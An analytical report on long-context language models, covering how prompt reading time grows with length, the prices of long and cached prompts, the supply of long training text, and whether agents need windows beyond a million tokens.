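Cost and delay probably won't stop flagship windows from reaching a few million tokens, but reading 10 million would be very slow for a model that relies heavily on full attention. If the trend Epoch AI measured continues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would need about 19 minutes to read a new prompt of that length, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 would need about two. Agents that reuse the same history at every step would wait much less, and the price of reusing it fell sharply in 2026.

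### Why long prompts take disproportionately long

In full attention, a model compares each token with itself and every earlier token. A prompt of 4 tokens needs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 comparisons, and a prompt of 8 tokens needs 36. A prompt of n tokens needs n(n + 1)/2 comparisons, which is close to n²/2 when n is large. Each full-attention layer therefore makes about 500 billion comparisons for a million tokens and about 50 trillion for 10 million.

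Attention is only part of the work, though. The model also puts every token through calculations that take the same time however long the prompt is. The total reading time therefore has one part that grows with the length and another that grows with its square:

T = α + βx + γx²

Here T is the time to first token in seconds and x is the length of the prompt in millions of tokens. α covers fixed delays such as network latency, β is the time each million tokens takes regardless of prompt length, and γ measures how strongly the curve bends upward. The squared part equals the proportional part when x = β/γ. Well below that length, the reading time of a model with full attention is almost proportional to the length of the prompt.

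### Epoch's timings

In 2026 Epoch AI measured this curve for two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and two GPT-5.6 models (Sol and Terra), with reasoning turned off. It sent them 262 prompts, ranging from 50,000 tokens to 850,000 for the GPT models and 900,000 for the Claude models. The prompts contained text from old books on Project Gutenberg and an instruction to answer only "OK". A model has to read the whole prompt before it can answer, so for long prompts most of the delay is reading time.

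Each prompt opened with the same text of about 2,050 tokens, which the provider had already stored. A random 16-digit number followed, so the provider couldn't reuse stored results for the rest of the prompt. The shared opening made the timings steadier, perhaps because it sent every request to the same group of machines. Epoch also shuffled the order of the prompt lengths in each round so that a busy period wouldn't slow down only the long prompts.

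| Model | Prompts | α | β | γ | 95% interval for γ | Fitted time at 850,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 | 0.65 | 5.54 | 8.03 | 6.8 to 9.1 | 11 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 0.59 | 11.57 | 10.42 | 9.0 to 13.0 | 18 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 112 | 0.47 | 13.12 | −0.21 | −1.2 to 1.3 | 11 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48 | 1.80 | 20.36 | 1.58 | −6.3 to 9.7 | 20 s |

For the two GPT models, each added token clearly takes longer to read as the prompt grows. Adding 10,000 tokens to a prompt for Sol adds 0.14 seconds at 100,000 tokens and 0.32 seconds at a million. For Sonnet 5 it adds 0.13 seconds at either length, and the slightly negative γ means only that Epoch could detect no curvature. The measurements for Opus 5 were much noisier. The interval for its curvature includes zero but also values nearly as high as Sol's, so the evidence that reading time grows almost linearly is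 good for Sonnet and weak for Opus.

Queues and busy servers can only lengthen response times, which could distort an ordinary fit. Epoch therefore repeated the analysis with two methods that treat such delays purely as added time. The curves differed slightly in height, but those for the GPT models still bent upward and Sonnet's stayed close to a straight line.

Epoch concludes that full attention contributes much less to the reading time of these Claude models, as it would in the mixed and sparse designs that many open models use. But the timings alone can't rule out that Anthropic uses more chips for longer prompts, which would make its curve look straighter even if the work still grew with the square of the length. Anthropic charges no more per token for long prompts on these two models, which makes that explanation less likely, though Epoch warns that prices don't necessarily reflect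 costs.

Within today's windows, the difference hardly matters to a user. Terra and Sonnet 5 both take about 11 seconds to read 850,000 tokens.

### What the curves imply at 10 million tokens

Sol's fitted curve gives 0.59 + 11.57 × 10 + 10.42 × 10² = 1,158 seconds at 10 million tokens, or just over 19 minutes. Epoch uses a straight line for the Claude models because the evidence doesn't support a curve. Sonnet's line gives 0.49 + 12.94 × 10 = 130 seconds. The table applies the same method to Epoch's other models. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Epoch gives γ and the fitted times at two lengths, which are enough to work out the rest of the curve.

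| Model | 1 million tokens | 2 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14 s | 44 s | 14 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23 s | 65 s | 19 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 s | 89 s | 23 min |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18 s | 44 s | 10 min |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 s | 26 s | 2 min |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 s | 45 s | 4 min |

Epoch calls its extrapolation a stress test, not a forecast, because the measurements stop before a million tokens and the systems could behave differently beyond that. The uncertainty in γ also matters a hundred times more at 10 million tokens. With γ at the top of its interval, Sonnet would take about 4 minutes, still far less than Sol. Opus would take about 18 minutes, so the table's figure of 4 minutes for Opus is little more than a guess.

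The figures for 2 million tokens are more reliable, and they don't look prohibitive. Even GPT-6 Astra would take about a minute and a half, which is tolerable for someone who wants an answer about a whole archive. Delay therefore doesn't explain well why no flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google now accepts 2 million tokens.

OpenAI has also shown that it can reduce the curvature. GPT-6.1 Sol's γ is 4.77, 59% lower than GPT-6 Sol's. The newer model takes a second longer to respond at 50,000 tokens but is 2.3 seconds faster at 850,000. At 10 million tokens, the change would cut the wait from 21 minutes to 10. OpenAI kept the price the same, so the change doesn't seem to have made the model much more expensive to run.

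The 19-minute wait applies only when a model reads 10 million tokens from scratch. An agent usually adds a little to a history that the model has already read, and the provider can keep that history's KV cache. If the agent adds 10,000 tokens to a stored history of 10 million, each search needs about 100 billion new comparisons, a five-hundredth of the number needed to reread everything. On Epoch's curve, Sol would read the added tokens in 2.2 seconds, plus the time to load the cache.

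This works only while the provider keeps the cache. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the standard cache lasts five minutes, and customers can pay more to store it for an hour. DeepSeek keeps caches on solid-state drives for much longer, at least three days. With a 10-million-token window, an expired cache would mean a wait of several minutes on most of the models in the table.

### The price of a full window

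The table gives the price of sending 900,000 tokens, which nearly fills a million-token window but leaves room for an answer. The price doesn't include the answer.

| Model | Input price per million tokens, short prompts | Input price per million tokens, long prompts | Long prompts start above | Cost of 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $20.00 | 272,000 | $18.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $8.00 | – | $7.20 |
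| Gemini 4 Argon | $4.00 | $4.00 | – | $3.60 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | 100,000 | $0.45 |
| Muse Ember (Meta) | $0.10 | $0.30 | 200,000 | $0.27 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $0.30 | – | $0.27 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.20 | 272,000 | $0.18 |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the price of Fable 5.2, and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* gives the prices of the Gemini models. Argon cost half as much until a promotion ended at the end of November. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, at a listed base price of $8 per million input tokens. At that rate, 900,000 tokens cost $7.20, the same as on Fable 5.2, or $14.40 if it carries the same surcharge as GPT-6 Astra.

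OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-6 Astra and raises its output price by half for any prompt above 272,000 tokens. The higher prices apply to the whole request, including the tokens below the threshold, so a prompt of exactly 272,000 tokens costs $2.72 to read, while one of 273,000 costs $5.46. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* describes a proportionally bigger jump, from $0.01 for 100,000 tokens to about $0.05 for 101,000. Customers therefore have a good reason to keep their prompts just below these limits.

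Epoch's timings suggest that OpenAI's surcharge roughly matches the extra work. Excluding the fixed delay, the reading time per token (β + γx) rises by 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol and doubles for GPT-5.6 Terra between 100,000 and 900,000 tokens. OpenAI's *Pricing* shows the input price doubling for both models.

The same timings may explain why the cheapest models often have the steepest surcharges. β is 5.5 for Terra and 20.5 for GPT-6 Astra, while γ is 8.0 for Terra and 11.6 for Astra. Terra, the cheaper model, saves much more time on ordinary calculations than on attention, so long prompts raise its costs by a larger percentage. The squared part of the reading time equals the proportional part at about 690,000 tokens for Terra and 1.76 million for Astra.

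Surcharges for long prompts used to be more common on flagship models. Willison, in *20 posts tagged “long-context”*, records that Google charged $3.50 per million tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, and $7 above 128,000 tokens. Anthropic doubled the input price above 200,000 tokens when it gave Claude Sonnet 4 a million-token window in August 2025. Google still has a surcharge on the older Gemini 3.1 Pro, but neither company has one on its current flagship. This suggests that the extra cost of long prompts is now small enough for them to absorb, or that they have chosen to subsidise it.

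However, filling a frontier model's context window has not become steadily cheaper. OpenAI charges $2 per million tokens for prompts of any length on GPT-4.1, its first model with a million-token window. GPT-6 Astra's rate for long prompts is ten times as high. Astra is a much better model, and GPT-6 Luna offers a window of the same size at a tenth of GPT-4.1's price. But developers have used much of their efficiency gains to run stronger models, as they have with memory.

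At current rates, a prompt of 10 million tokens would cost $40 on Gemini 4 Argon, $80 on Claude Fable 5.2, and $200 on GPT-6 Astra at its long-prompt rate. Astra's rate probably wouldn't cover the cost of the computing, though. If OpenAI raised its price in line with Astra's extrapolated reading time, the prompt would cost about $850. A law firm might pay that to search the records of a large case, but hardly anyone would pay it for routine questions.

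### Cached history and the cost of agents

For agents, the price of cached input matters more than the price of new input. An agent might take hundreds of steps on one task, and the model needs the full history at each step. With caching, the provider charges the full rate or slightly more to store the history, and a much lower rate each time that history is reused.

In an example from Epoch AI, each step adds 1,000 tokens of new input and produces 1,000 tokens of output. The next table extends the example to 100 steps and compares a history of 100,000 tokens with one of 900,000, assuming that the history is already cached and stays about the same length.

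| Model | 100 steps, 100,000 tokens of history | 100 steps, 900,000 tokens of history | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $16.25 | $190.00 | 11.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $16.25 | $96.25 | 5.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, without a surcharge | $9.00 | $41.00 | 4.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7.00 | $23.00 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4.40 | $20.40 | 4.6 |

For Fable 5.2, each step with the longer history costs $0.23, made up of $0.18 for the cached tokens, $0.01 to store the new input and $0.04 for the output. At that rate, 100 steps cost $23, compared with about $725 without caching. The longer history is nine times as long as the shorter one, but the bill is only about three times as high, because output is most of the cost of a step with the shorter history.

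GPT-6 Astra's surcharge nearly doubles the bill for the longer history, which would have cost $96.25 at the lower rates, the same as on Fable 5. If GPT-6.2 Astra has the same surcharge, its bill rises from $41 to $80. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, avoids the surcharge by default by summarising the history before it reaches 272,000 tokens.

The price of cached input has fallen much faster than that of new input. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists cached input at $1 per million tokens for Fable 5 and $0.25 for Fable 5.1, with new input at $10 for both. Cached input for Fable 5.2 costs $0.20, a fifth of the Fable 5 price, while new input is only 20% cheaper than it was for Fable 5. OpenAI cut its cached rate from $1 for GPT-6 Astra to $0.40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Willison, in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*, calls "great news for longer running agentic sessions".

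At Fable 5.2's rates, 100 steps with a 10-million-token history would cost $205, about twice what Fable 5 charges for a history of 900,000 tokens. That is affordable for valuable work, but an agent that runs for days might take thousands of steps. 2,000 steps would cost $4,100, including $4,000 for rereading the history. A customer would have to decide whether the full history is worth that much more than a good summary.

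### The 10-million-token Gemini

Google tested Gemini 1.5 Pro at 10 million tokens in 2024, but according to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind chose not to release that version because of its high costs. The advertised window was therefore much shorter than what the model could accept.

That is good evidence about 2024, but Epoch doesn't give a figure for the cost or separate the cost of memory from that of computation. Google's prices give a rough idea of what customers would have paid. At the long-prompt rate of May 2024, 10 million tokens would have cost $70. Willison notes that Google's new caching option halved the price of reused input but added $4.50 per million tokens for each hour of storage. Reusing a 10-million-token history would have cost $35 each time, plus $45 an hour to store it.

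At Gemini 4 Argon's rate for cached input, each reuse would cost $2. Google could presumably offer a window of several million tokens for much less than in 2024, yet Argon's window stops at about a million. The high costs of 2024 don't fully explain this limit. Google may have more profitable uses for its chips, or expect too few customers to want a longer window.

### Near-linear reading at flagship quality

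Sonnet 5's reading time already grows nearly in proportion to input length up to 900,000 tokens. It is still uncertain whether a model can do the same at several million tokens and be as capable as a flagship. Subquadratic's SubQ Savant accepts 4 million, but the evidence for its quality at that length comes from fairly easy tasks. A flagship would be more convincing if its reading time grew nearly in proportion to input length up to 5 million tokens and it scored as well there on MRCR with eight needles as GPT-6 Astra does at 1 million.

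The price would matter as much as the speed. At Fable 5.2's current rates, a 5-million-token prompt would cost $40 to read and $1 each time an agent reused it. If a laboratory still offered that length without a surcharge after its launch promotions ended, cost would no longer be a good reason to expect windows to stay at a million tokens. If it charged several times more per token above a million, as Astra's curve suggests OpenAI might have to, longer windows would probably remain a specialist product.

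## Is there enough long material to train on?

A shortage of long documents probably won't stop context windows from growing past a million tokens. GPT-6 Astra already retrieves passages almost perfectly at that length, so OpenAI either had enough long training material or didn't need it. Single documents of several million tokens are very rare, though, so developers will have to assemble or generate most of the training text for longer windows. They can also train models on long tasks, but each attempt may take hours or days, which slows research.

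### From short text to long tasks

Training on long sequences takes a lot of compute, so developers do most of the training on short ones and increase the length near the end. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models, gives the full schedule for the largest, which has 375 billion parameters.

| Stage | Sequence length (tokens) | Training tokens | Share of total | Position base |
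|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8,192 | 15.1 trillion | 88.8% | 500,000 |
| Extension 1 | 32,768 | 1.09 trillion | 6.4% | 1 million |
| Extension 2 | 131,072 | 0.50 trillion | 3.0% | 10 million |
| Extensions 3 and 4 | 524,288 | 0.32 trillion | 1.9% | 10 million |

The last column is a setting for the signals that tell the model where each token is. The model rotates pairs of numbers in each token's key by an angle that grows with the token's position. It does the same to the query, the list of numbers that a later token compares with the keys. The difference between the two angles then depends on how far apart the tokens are. Pair number i turns by

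b^(−2i/d) radians per token,

where b is the base and d is how many numbers the model rotates. With this model's dimensions, the slowest pair turns only 1.4 degrees over 8,192 tokens. Over 524,288 tokens it would turn about 90 degrees, far beyond anything in pre-training. Raising the base to 10 million cuts that to 5 degrees, and the extension stages get the model used to the new angles.

Training on long tasks comes last. The K2-Horizon team trained separate copies of the model by reinforcement learning in areas such as search and tool use, merged them, and then trained the merged model on 330 billion tokens of demonstrations. For *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), Nvidia used about 34 billion tokens at a length of 262,144, including questions and answers that other models wrote about long papers and financial reports.

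DeepSeek trained its V4 models at their full advertised length. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company raised the sequence length from 4,000 tokens to 16,000, then 64,000 and finally a million while training on 32 to 33 trillion tokens.

Developers differ widely on how much extension training a model needs. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists budgets from under 20 billion tokens to 840 billion. The context lengths and model sizes also differ, but a fortyfold range suggests that nobody has established a minimum.

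### How rare long documents are

Most text on the web is short. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) gives a median document length of 244 tokens in a web collection and 77,297 in a collection of books. But open training sets contain fewer books than they used to. Books made up roughly 15% of The Pile in 2020 and under 0.2% of Dolma in 2024, and Dolma's successor has no books source at all.

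The Olmo team turned to scientific PDFs instead. The table shows the lengths of those with at least 8,000 tokens.

| Length (tokens) | Documents | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8K to 64K | 20.1 million | 365 billion |
| 64K to 128K | 1.05 million | 96 billion |
| 128K to 256K | 342,000 | 61 billion |
| 256K to 512K | 97,100 | 35 billion |
| 512K to 1M | 30,200 | 22 billion |
| Over 1M | 12,200 | 27 billion |

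Only about one document in 1,800 has more than a million tokens. The documents in the last row average 2.2 million tokens, so very few can be close to 10 million. Documents longer than 512K tokens contain 48 billion tokens altogether. A developer who used only these documents to fill K2-Horizon's longest stages would have to repeat each one six or seven times.

Large companies have more long documents to train on. In *Which Long Documents Matter?*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) drew on a quarter of the documents in Tencent's internal training collection and found 3 million with at least 128K tokens each, or at least 380 billion tokens in total. The Olmo pool has one-sixth as many documents of that length. At this length, the shortage mainly affects developers who rely on public data.

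Long text is also a small part of most extension stages. In the 256K stage of *ZGCM-1* (2026), only 31 billion of 181 billion tokens came from texts above 64K. Naturally long data made up 6.4% of the 131K stage in the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026). These small shares are weak evidence of a shortage, because developers have another reason to limit long text. Too much of it makes a model worse at short tasks. In a trial for *Olmo 3*, a mixture with two-thirds long text lowered scores on short tasks by 2.5 points, while one with a third lowered them by 0.8. The team then used about 17 billion tokens of long text for its smaller model, out of a pool of 639 billion.

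### Long files without long-range links

A product catalogue can run to a million tokens without any entry depending on another. A model can predict each entry from the few lines before it, so training on the catalogue does little to teach it to use earlier text. A novel or a legal case is more useful because a late passage may make sense only in light of an early one.

One way to measure this is to have an existing model predict each token twice, once with a long stretch of preceding text and once with a short one. A token counts as "key" if the long stretch makes it much more predictable and the model then predicts it well. The score for a document is simply

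density = key tokens / tokens scored.

Jia and colleagues kept documents with a density above 5% and compared them with random long documents. They trained three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 20 billion tokens each. One version received only short documents, while in the other two, long documents replaced 34% of the text.

| Long documents in the training text | RULER at 256K | LongBench v2 | MRCR up to 256K |
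|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 33.2% | 24.6% |
| Random | 73.1% | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| Selected for density | 77.2% | 35.0% | 25.6% |

Training on selected documents added nearly ten points on RULER's fairly easy tasks but only one on MRCR. The team measured the scores in the last two columns after further training on sequences of at most 64K, which may have reduced the differences. But the pattern was similar for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. Selection raised one of its recall scores at 128K from 62.8% to 83.5%, but didn't consistently improve its performance on tasks that require collecting information from across the input. More documents of this kind would probably help models find information, but there is little evidence so far that they would improve reasoning about it.

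The Olmo team had tried a similar filter and found it no better than discarding the most and least repetitive files. The team removed only the bottom fifth of documents, or the top and bottom fifths, while the Tencent filter was much stricter. Jia and colleagues also saw little difference when they copied the looser approach, so the two results don't conflict.

### Ways to make more long text

The easiest way to make long training material is to join short documents. Jia and colleagues found that, with a budget of 6 billion tokens, models trained on random long documents scored a modest 3.3 points higher on RULER at 128K than models trained on joined ones, with almost no difference at 8K. Joining the files of a code repository should work better, because a function in one file often calls code in another, but the study excluded repositories and so didn't test this.

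Developers can also add long-range links to documents that lack them. For *Olmo 3*, the team split documents into sections of 8K to 32K tokens, picked out prominent terms, and had a model write tasks about them. One type of task is to count how often certain words occur in a section. The model writing the tasks needs only a short window, so developers don't need a long-context model to train one. Adding these tasks gave better RULER scores than natural documents alone. The links they create are no longer than a section, but a program can count words in 10 million tokens as easily as in 10,000, so the method could create much longer links.

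Tests of fully synthetic documents have been less relevant. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports gains on both short and long text, but the longest document in its test set had only 36,319 tokens.

Records of agents' work may become the largest source of long text, because developers can produce more of them by running more agents. In *TrajLong* (2026), records of coding work average about 83,000 tokens and records of search work about 66,000, compared with 5,500 for the ordinary training text in the same mixture. Later steps in these records often depend on a file or an error message from much earlier. But in one version of the training, the model learned to predict only 23% of the coding tokens and 10% of the search tokens. The rest served only as context, so a 10-billion-token collection provides less training than its size suggests.

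Reinforcement learning may need far fewer documents. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) describes training models to reconstruct the 14,000 longest documents from collections of books, papers and code, a tiny number by the standards of pre-training. Training on these produced better results than training on random documents, and training on the shortest ones didn't improve a Qwen model that already had a million-token window.

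### Working beyond the trained length

Developers wouldn't need training text at the full length if models could handle inputs much longer than those they trained on, but the evidence that they can is mixed. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) reports some success. Only about 24% of the document examples in its final recipe had 100,000 tokens or more. But the accuracy of Alibaba's sparse-attention model fell by more than half when the input was twice as long as its training sequences.

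Position signals explain part of the difficulty. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) extended a model's context window using 100 billion tokens and compared two ways of handling position. Stretching the slower rotations gave 76.9% on RULER at 64K, while removing the rotations gave 85.0%. The data were the same, so a low score on long inputs doesn't necessarily mean a model lacked long documents.

Mirendil (2026), a start-up that builds tools for AI research, says its coding model Fern has a context window of up to 10 million tokens, "enough for days of an agent's work", and that pre-training the model behind it cost less than $10 million in computing. The company has reportedly found that Fern's prediction error on code keeps falling as the context grows to about 10 million tokens, but its announcement gives no figures for prediction error.

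If the result holds, it would be good evidence that code contains useful links across millions of tokens and that a model can learn to use them. But error could also fall because later files happen to be more repetitive. To rule that out, Mirendil would have to compare the model's error on the same tokens with 1 million and with 10 million tokens of preceding text.

### Slower experiments

Training a model on long practice tasks is slower than training it on existing documents. The model can process all the tokens of an existing document in parallel, but in a practice attempt it has to write its own tokens one after another and wait for its tools.

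Suppose an agent writes 50 tokens a second and produces a fifth of the tokens in each attempt, with the rest coming from elsewhere. An attempt of a million tokens takes a little over an hour, and one of 10 million takes 11 hours, not counting time spent waiting for tools. If training needs 500 rounds, each starting after the previous one ends, it takes 23 days with the shorter attempts and 231 days with the longer ones.

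Researchers face the same delay, and Noam Brown bases his case for long timelines on it. In the remarks that Epoch AI quotes, he adds that researchers can run some experiments in parallel but often need the result of one before they can choose the next. A team that needs 50 results in sequence would wait about six days if each took three hours, and nearly a year if each took a week.

Models may also succeed at long tasks too rarely to learn much from them. Epoch suggests running many more attempts. If 2% of attempts succeed, a developer needs 114 for a 90% chance of at least one success. Those attempts can run at the same time, so a low success rate mostly increases the computing power needed, while longer attempts make training take longer.

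The delay is still manageable at current lengths. Reinforcement learning for the largest model in *K2-Horizon* took only 4.7 days, partly because the team trained copies of the model for different areas in parallel and merged them in minutes. Developers could also shorten some attempts by starting them from a saved point partway through a task. Brown's argument is a good reason to expect slower progress on tasks lasting weeks, but it applies much less to a window of a few million tokens, which a busy agent can fill in hours.

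### Testing the supply of long-range text

The Tencent experiments come closest to isolating the effect of long-range data, but they used small models and stopped at 256K tokens. A decisive test would train copies of one capable model on million-token sequences, keeping the total number of tokens and the share of long text the same. Only the amount of distinct text with strong long-range links would vary, for example between 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion tokens. Repeats or weakly linked long documents would make up the rest of the long text.

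If accuracy on eight-needle MRCR and GraphWalks at a million tokens of context were still rising after training on 100 billion tokens of long documents, supply would be a constraint. If it levelled off at 1 billion, even the public PDFs would probably be enough. Training one more copy of the model on generated text instead of natural documents would show whether developers could use it to make up for a shortage.

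## Do users need more than a million tokens?

Few users seem to need more than a million tokens at once. The average prompt is a few thousand tokens long, and even programmers who complain about short windows mostly describe filling less than a million. Agents that work for days are the most likely to need longer windows. But they can search files, keep notes and pass parts of a job to helper agents, and in several tests these methods worked better than giving the model everything at once.

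### How long prompts are

The best public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of over 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000 in late 2025, slightly more than doubling each year. Programming prompts often exceeded 20,000 tokens, while other prompts stayed short and hardly grew.

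An average prompt therefore took up about 0.6% of a million-token window. If prompts kept growing at the same rate, the average would reach a million tokens in about 2032, and a 20,000-token programming prompt would get there in late 2030. Part of the growth came from a shift toward programming, which rose from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to over half by the end of the year. That shift would have raised the average even if prompts for each kind of task had stayed the same length.

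The number of requests has grown much faster than their length. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), OpenRouter's volume rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, or nearly 14,000-fold. Even if requests became ten times longer, their number must have grown about 1,400-fold. Some of that growth came from OpenRouter gaining customers, but the increase still suggests that developers have mostly wanted to send more requests rather than longer ones.

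An average can also hide a few very long prompts. Suppose one prompt in 200 contains 500,000 tokens and the rest contain 3,500 each. The average is still about 6,000, but the long prompts account for 42% of all tokens.

Agents complicate the figures further because they resend the whole history at every step. *More Context, More Cost?* (Eisele, 2026) describes a conversation of twenty requests, the first with 10,000 tokens and each later one 10,000 longer than the last. The requests total 2.1 million tokens, although the average is 105,000 and the longest is 200,000. Eisele, who works at IBM, says colleagues regularly ask for a larger window and are surprised by how much their conversations cost.

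Low use is only weak evidence of low demand. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that prices and model availability affect their data. The data also end before Anthropic and OpenAI made a million tokens standard on their flagship models. Many models of that period lost accuracy on long inputs, so users had good reason to keep prompts short. Agent software also shortens the history before it fills the window, so a job that would use 3 million tokens in a large enough window appears in the data as many shorter prompts.

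### Codex and Claude Code

Two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, run on models that accept about a million tokens. By default, Codex compacts the history before it reaches 272,000 tokens, while Claude Code has used the full million on several paid plans since March 2026.

Codex briefly allowed 372,000 input tokens for GPT-5.6, but the next version cut the limit to 272,000, according to *Is GPT-5.6's Context 1.05M, 500K, or 400K?* (2026). The lower limit plus the 128,000 tokens reserved for output gives the 400,000 that OpenAI quotes for the product. *OpenAI's Codex Context Cut Puts Enterprise AI Coding Workflows on Notice* reports that OpenAI gave no public reason for the cut. Users who wanted the old limit back quoted a post from an OpenAI engineer, who said the higher limit had used up subscribers' allowances faster than intended.

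In August, OpenAI let ChatGPT subscribers turn on the full window in Codex. The engineer who announced the change said the company had tuned the default for performance and cost, according to *Codex 中 GPT-5.6 Sol 百万上下文放开* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. Epoch AI reports that senior OpenAI employees advise against raising the default, and that the company describes avoiding "context bloat" as a key design goal for Codex. Another engineer mentioned server capacity, and the default also avoids OpenAI's surcharge for long prompts.

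Anthropic says it made the default longer because this means "fewer compactions and more of the conversation kept intact". Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* supports this with statements from customers. One customer raised its agent's window from 200,000 tokens to 500,000 and found that the agent used fewer tokens overall. The maker of a code-review agent said that large changes hadn't fitted into 200,000 tokens, so the agent read them in pieces and missed connections between files.

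A third customer reported 15% fewer compactions, which is surprisingly few, because a window five times as long should prevent about 80% of them if the amount of work stays the same. Perhaps only some of the customer's users had the longer window, or they loaded more material once they could. Anthropic chose these statements for a product launch, so they are not a fair sample. They describe real problems with 200,000 tokens, but none with a million.

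The two products may be converging. *Autocompact at 400k Feels About Right* (Spletzer, 2026) reports that after a December update, Claude Code offered to compact at 400,000 tokens by default. Spletzer, a programmer, already tries to stay below 200,000. In online discussions of OpenAI's cut, some programmers said they choose to start afresh at around 250,000 tokens, while others regularly use 300,000 to 500,000. One of the heaviest users described sessions of 4 to 16 hours that reach 500,000 to 750,000. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that 272,000 tokens is too few for some programmers and that a million is enough for nearly all.

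### How agents work around the limit

**Retrieval** uses a search program to rank documents by how well they match a question, then puts only the best matches in the model's window. Simple versions count shared words and give rare words more weight. Retrieval works on collections of any size, but it can miss a relevant passage that uses different words, or one whose importance becomes clear only after reading something else.

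**Compaction** shortens material the model has already read. The testing software described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* can summarise that material, delete old tool results or drop part of the message history.

The losses add up over a long job. Suppose an agent works through 3 million tokens, each summary takes 20,000 tokens, and a given detail has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction. With a limit of 272,000 tokens, the agent compacts 11 times and an early detail has a 31% chance of surviving to the end. With a limit of a million, it compacts three times and the chance rises to 73%. A 3-million-token window would keep every detail, though the model would still have to find the ones it needed.

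**Notes** kept in files avoid repeated summarising, and files can also hold raw material. The system in *Building an internal agent* turns any message of more than 10,000 tokens into a file and leaves only the first 1,000 tokens in the window. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a similar option for Codex that lets the model keep notes across windows and search earlier windows. OpenAI says compaction can lose details such as why a fix failed, and it planned to make the new method Astra's default within weeks.

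Each **helper agent** has its own context window. If a main agent gives ten helpers 200,000 tokens each and gets back ten reports of 2,000 tokens, the team has read 2 million tokens but the main window has gained only 20,000. The helpers can also work at the same time. But if one helper reads a promise and another reads the letter that breaks it, neither may mention the passage that matters.

**Recursive language models** treat a long input as data for a program. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tested a design in which the software stores the input outside the window and gives the model only its length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. The model then writes code to search the text or cut it into pieces. The code can call a model on each piece, store the results and combine them, while the main window receives only short extracts of what the code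 prints. A simple loop can start thousands of these calls, whereas a main agent with ordinary helpers has to write out each assignment.

### Tests against reading everything at once

Zhang and colleagues compared these methods using GPT-5, which accepts 272,000 input tokens. The recursive versions used the cheaper GPT-5 mini to process pieces of the text. In CodeQA, the model answers questions about a code repository. In BrowseComp-Plus, it answers questions that require evidence from several of 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, it must classify nearly every entry in a long list and combine the results, and in OOLONG-Pairs it must consider nearly every pair of entries. The table gives scores in percent.

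| Method | CodeQA, 23K to 4.2M tokens | BrowseComp-Plus, 6M to 11M | OOLONG, 131K | OOLONG-Pairs, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input in the window | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent with retrieval | 22.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent searching a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive design, no calls on pieces | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
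| Recursive design, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive design, three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The most striking result is on BrowseComp-Plus, where a coding agent with the documents stored in a file correctly answered 94% of the questions about a collection at least twenty times as large as the model's context window. For questions that depend on a few documents, a good search can evidently replace a very long window.

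The score in the first row is zero because the documents didn't fit in the context window, so it doesn't show that reading everything works badly. The same problem lowered the score on CodeQA. A fair test would need a model that accepts 11 million tokens and reads them as accurately as GPT-6 Astra reads a million.

The inputs for the two OOLONG tests did fit in the context window. On OOLONG, reading everything beat both retrieval and the recursive design without calls on pieces, which had to rely on tricks such as searching for keywords. But with only 50 tasks, a score of 44% has a standard error of about seven points, so most of the gaps in that column could be chance. GPT-5 failed much more clearly on OOLONG-Pairs, scoring almost zero on just 32,000 tokens, so a longer window wouldn't have helped. It needed to work through the pairs systematically, which a program can do.

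Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder also did better with the full input in some tests. On OOLONG, a coding agent scored 36% with the text in its window and 24% with it in a file. The recursive design scored 48% with one level of calls but 26% with two, partly because the model often made errors in its code. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the experiments with DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, found that deeper recursion caused redundant calls, long delays and much higher token use.

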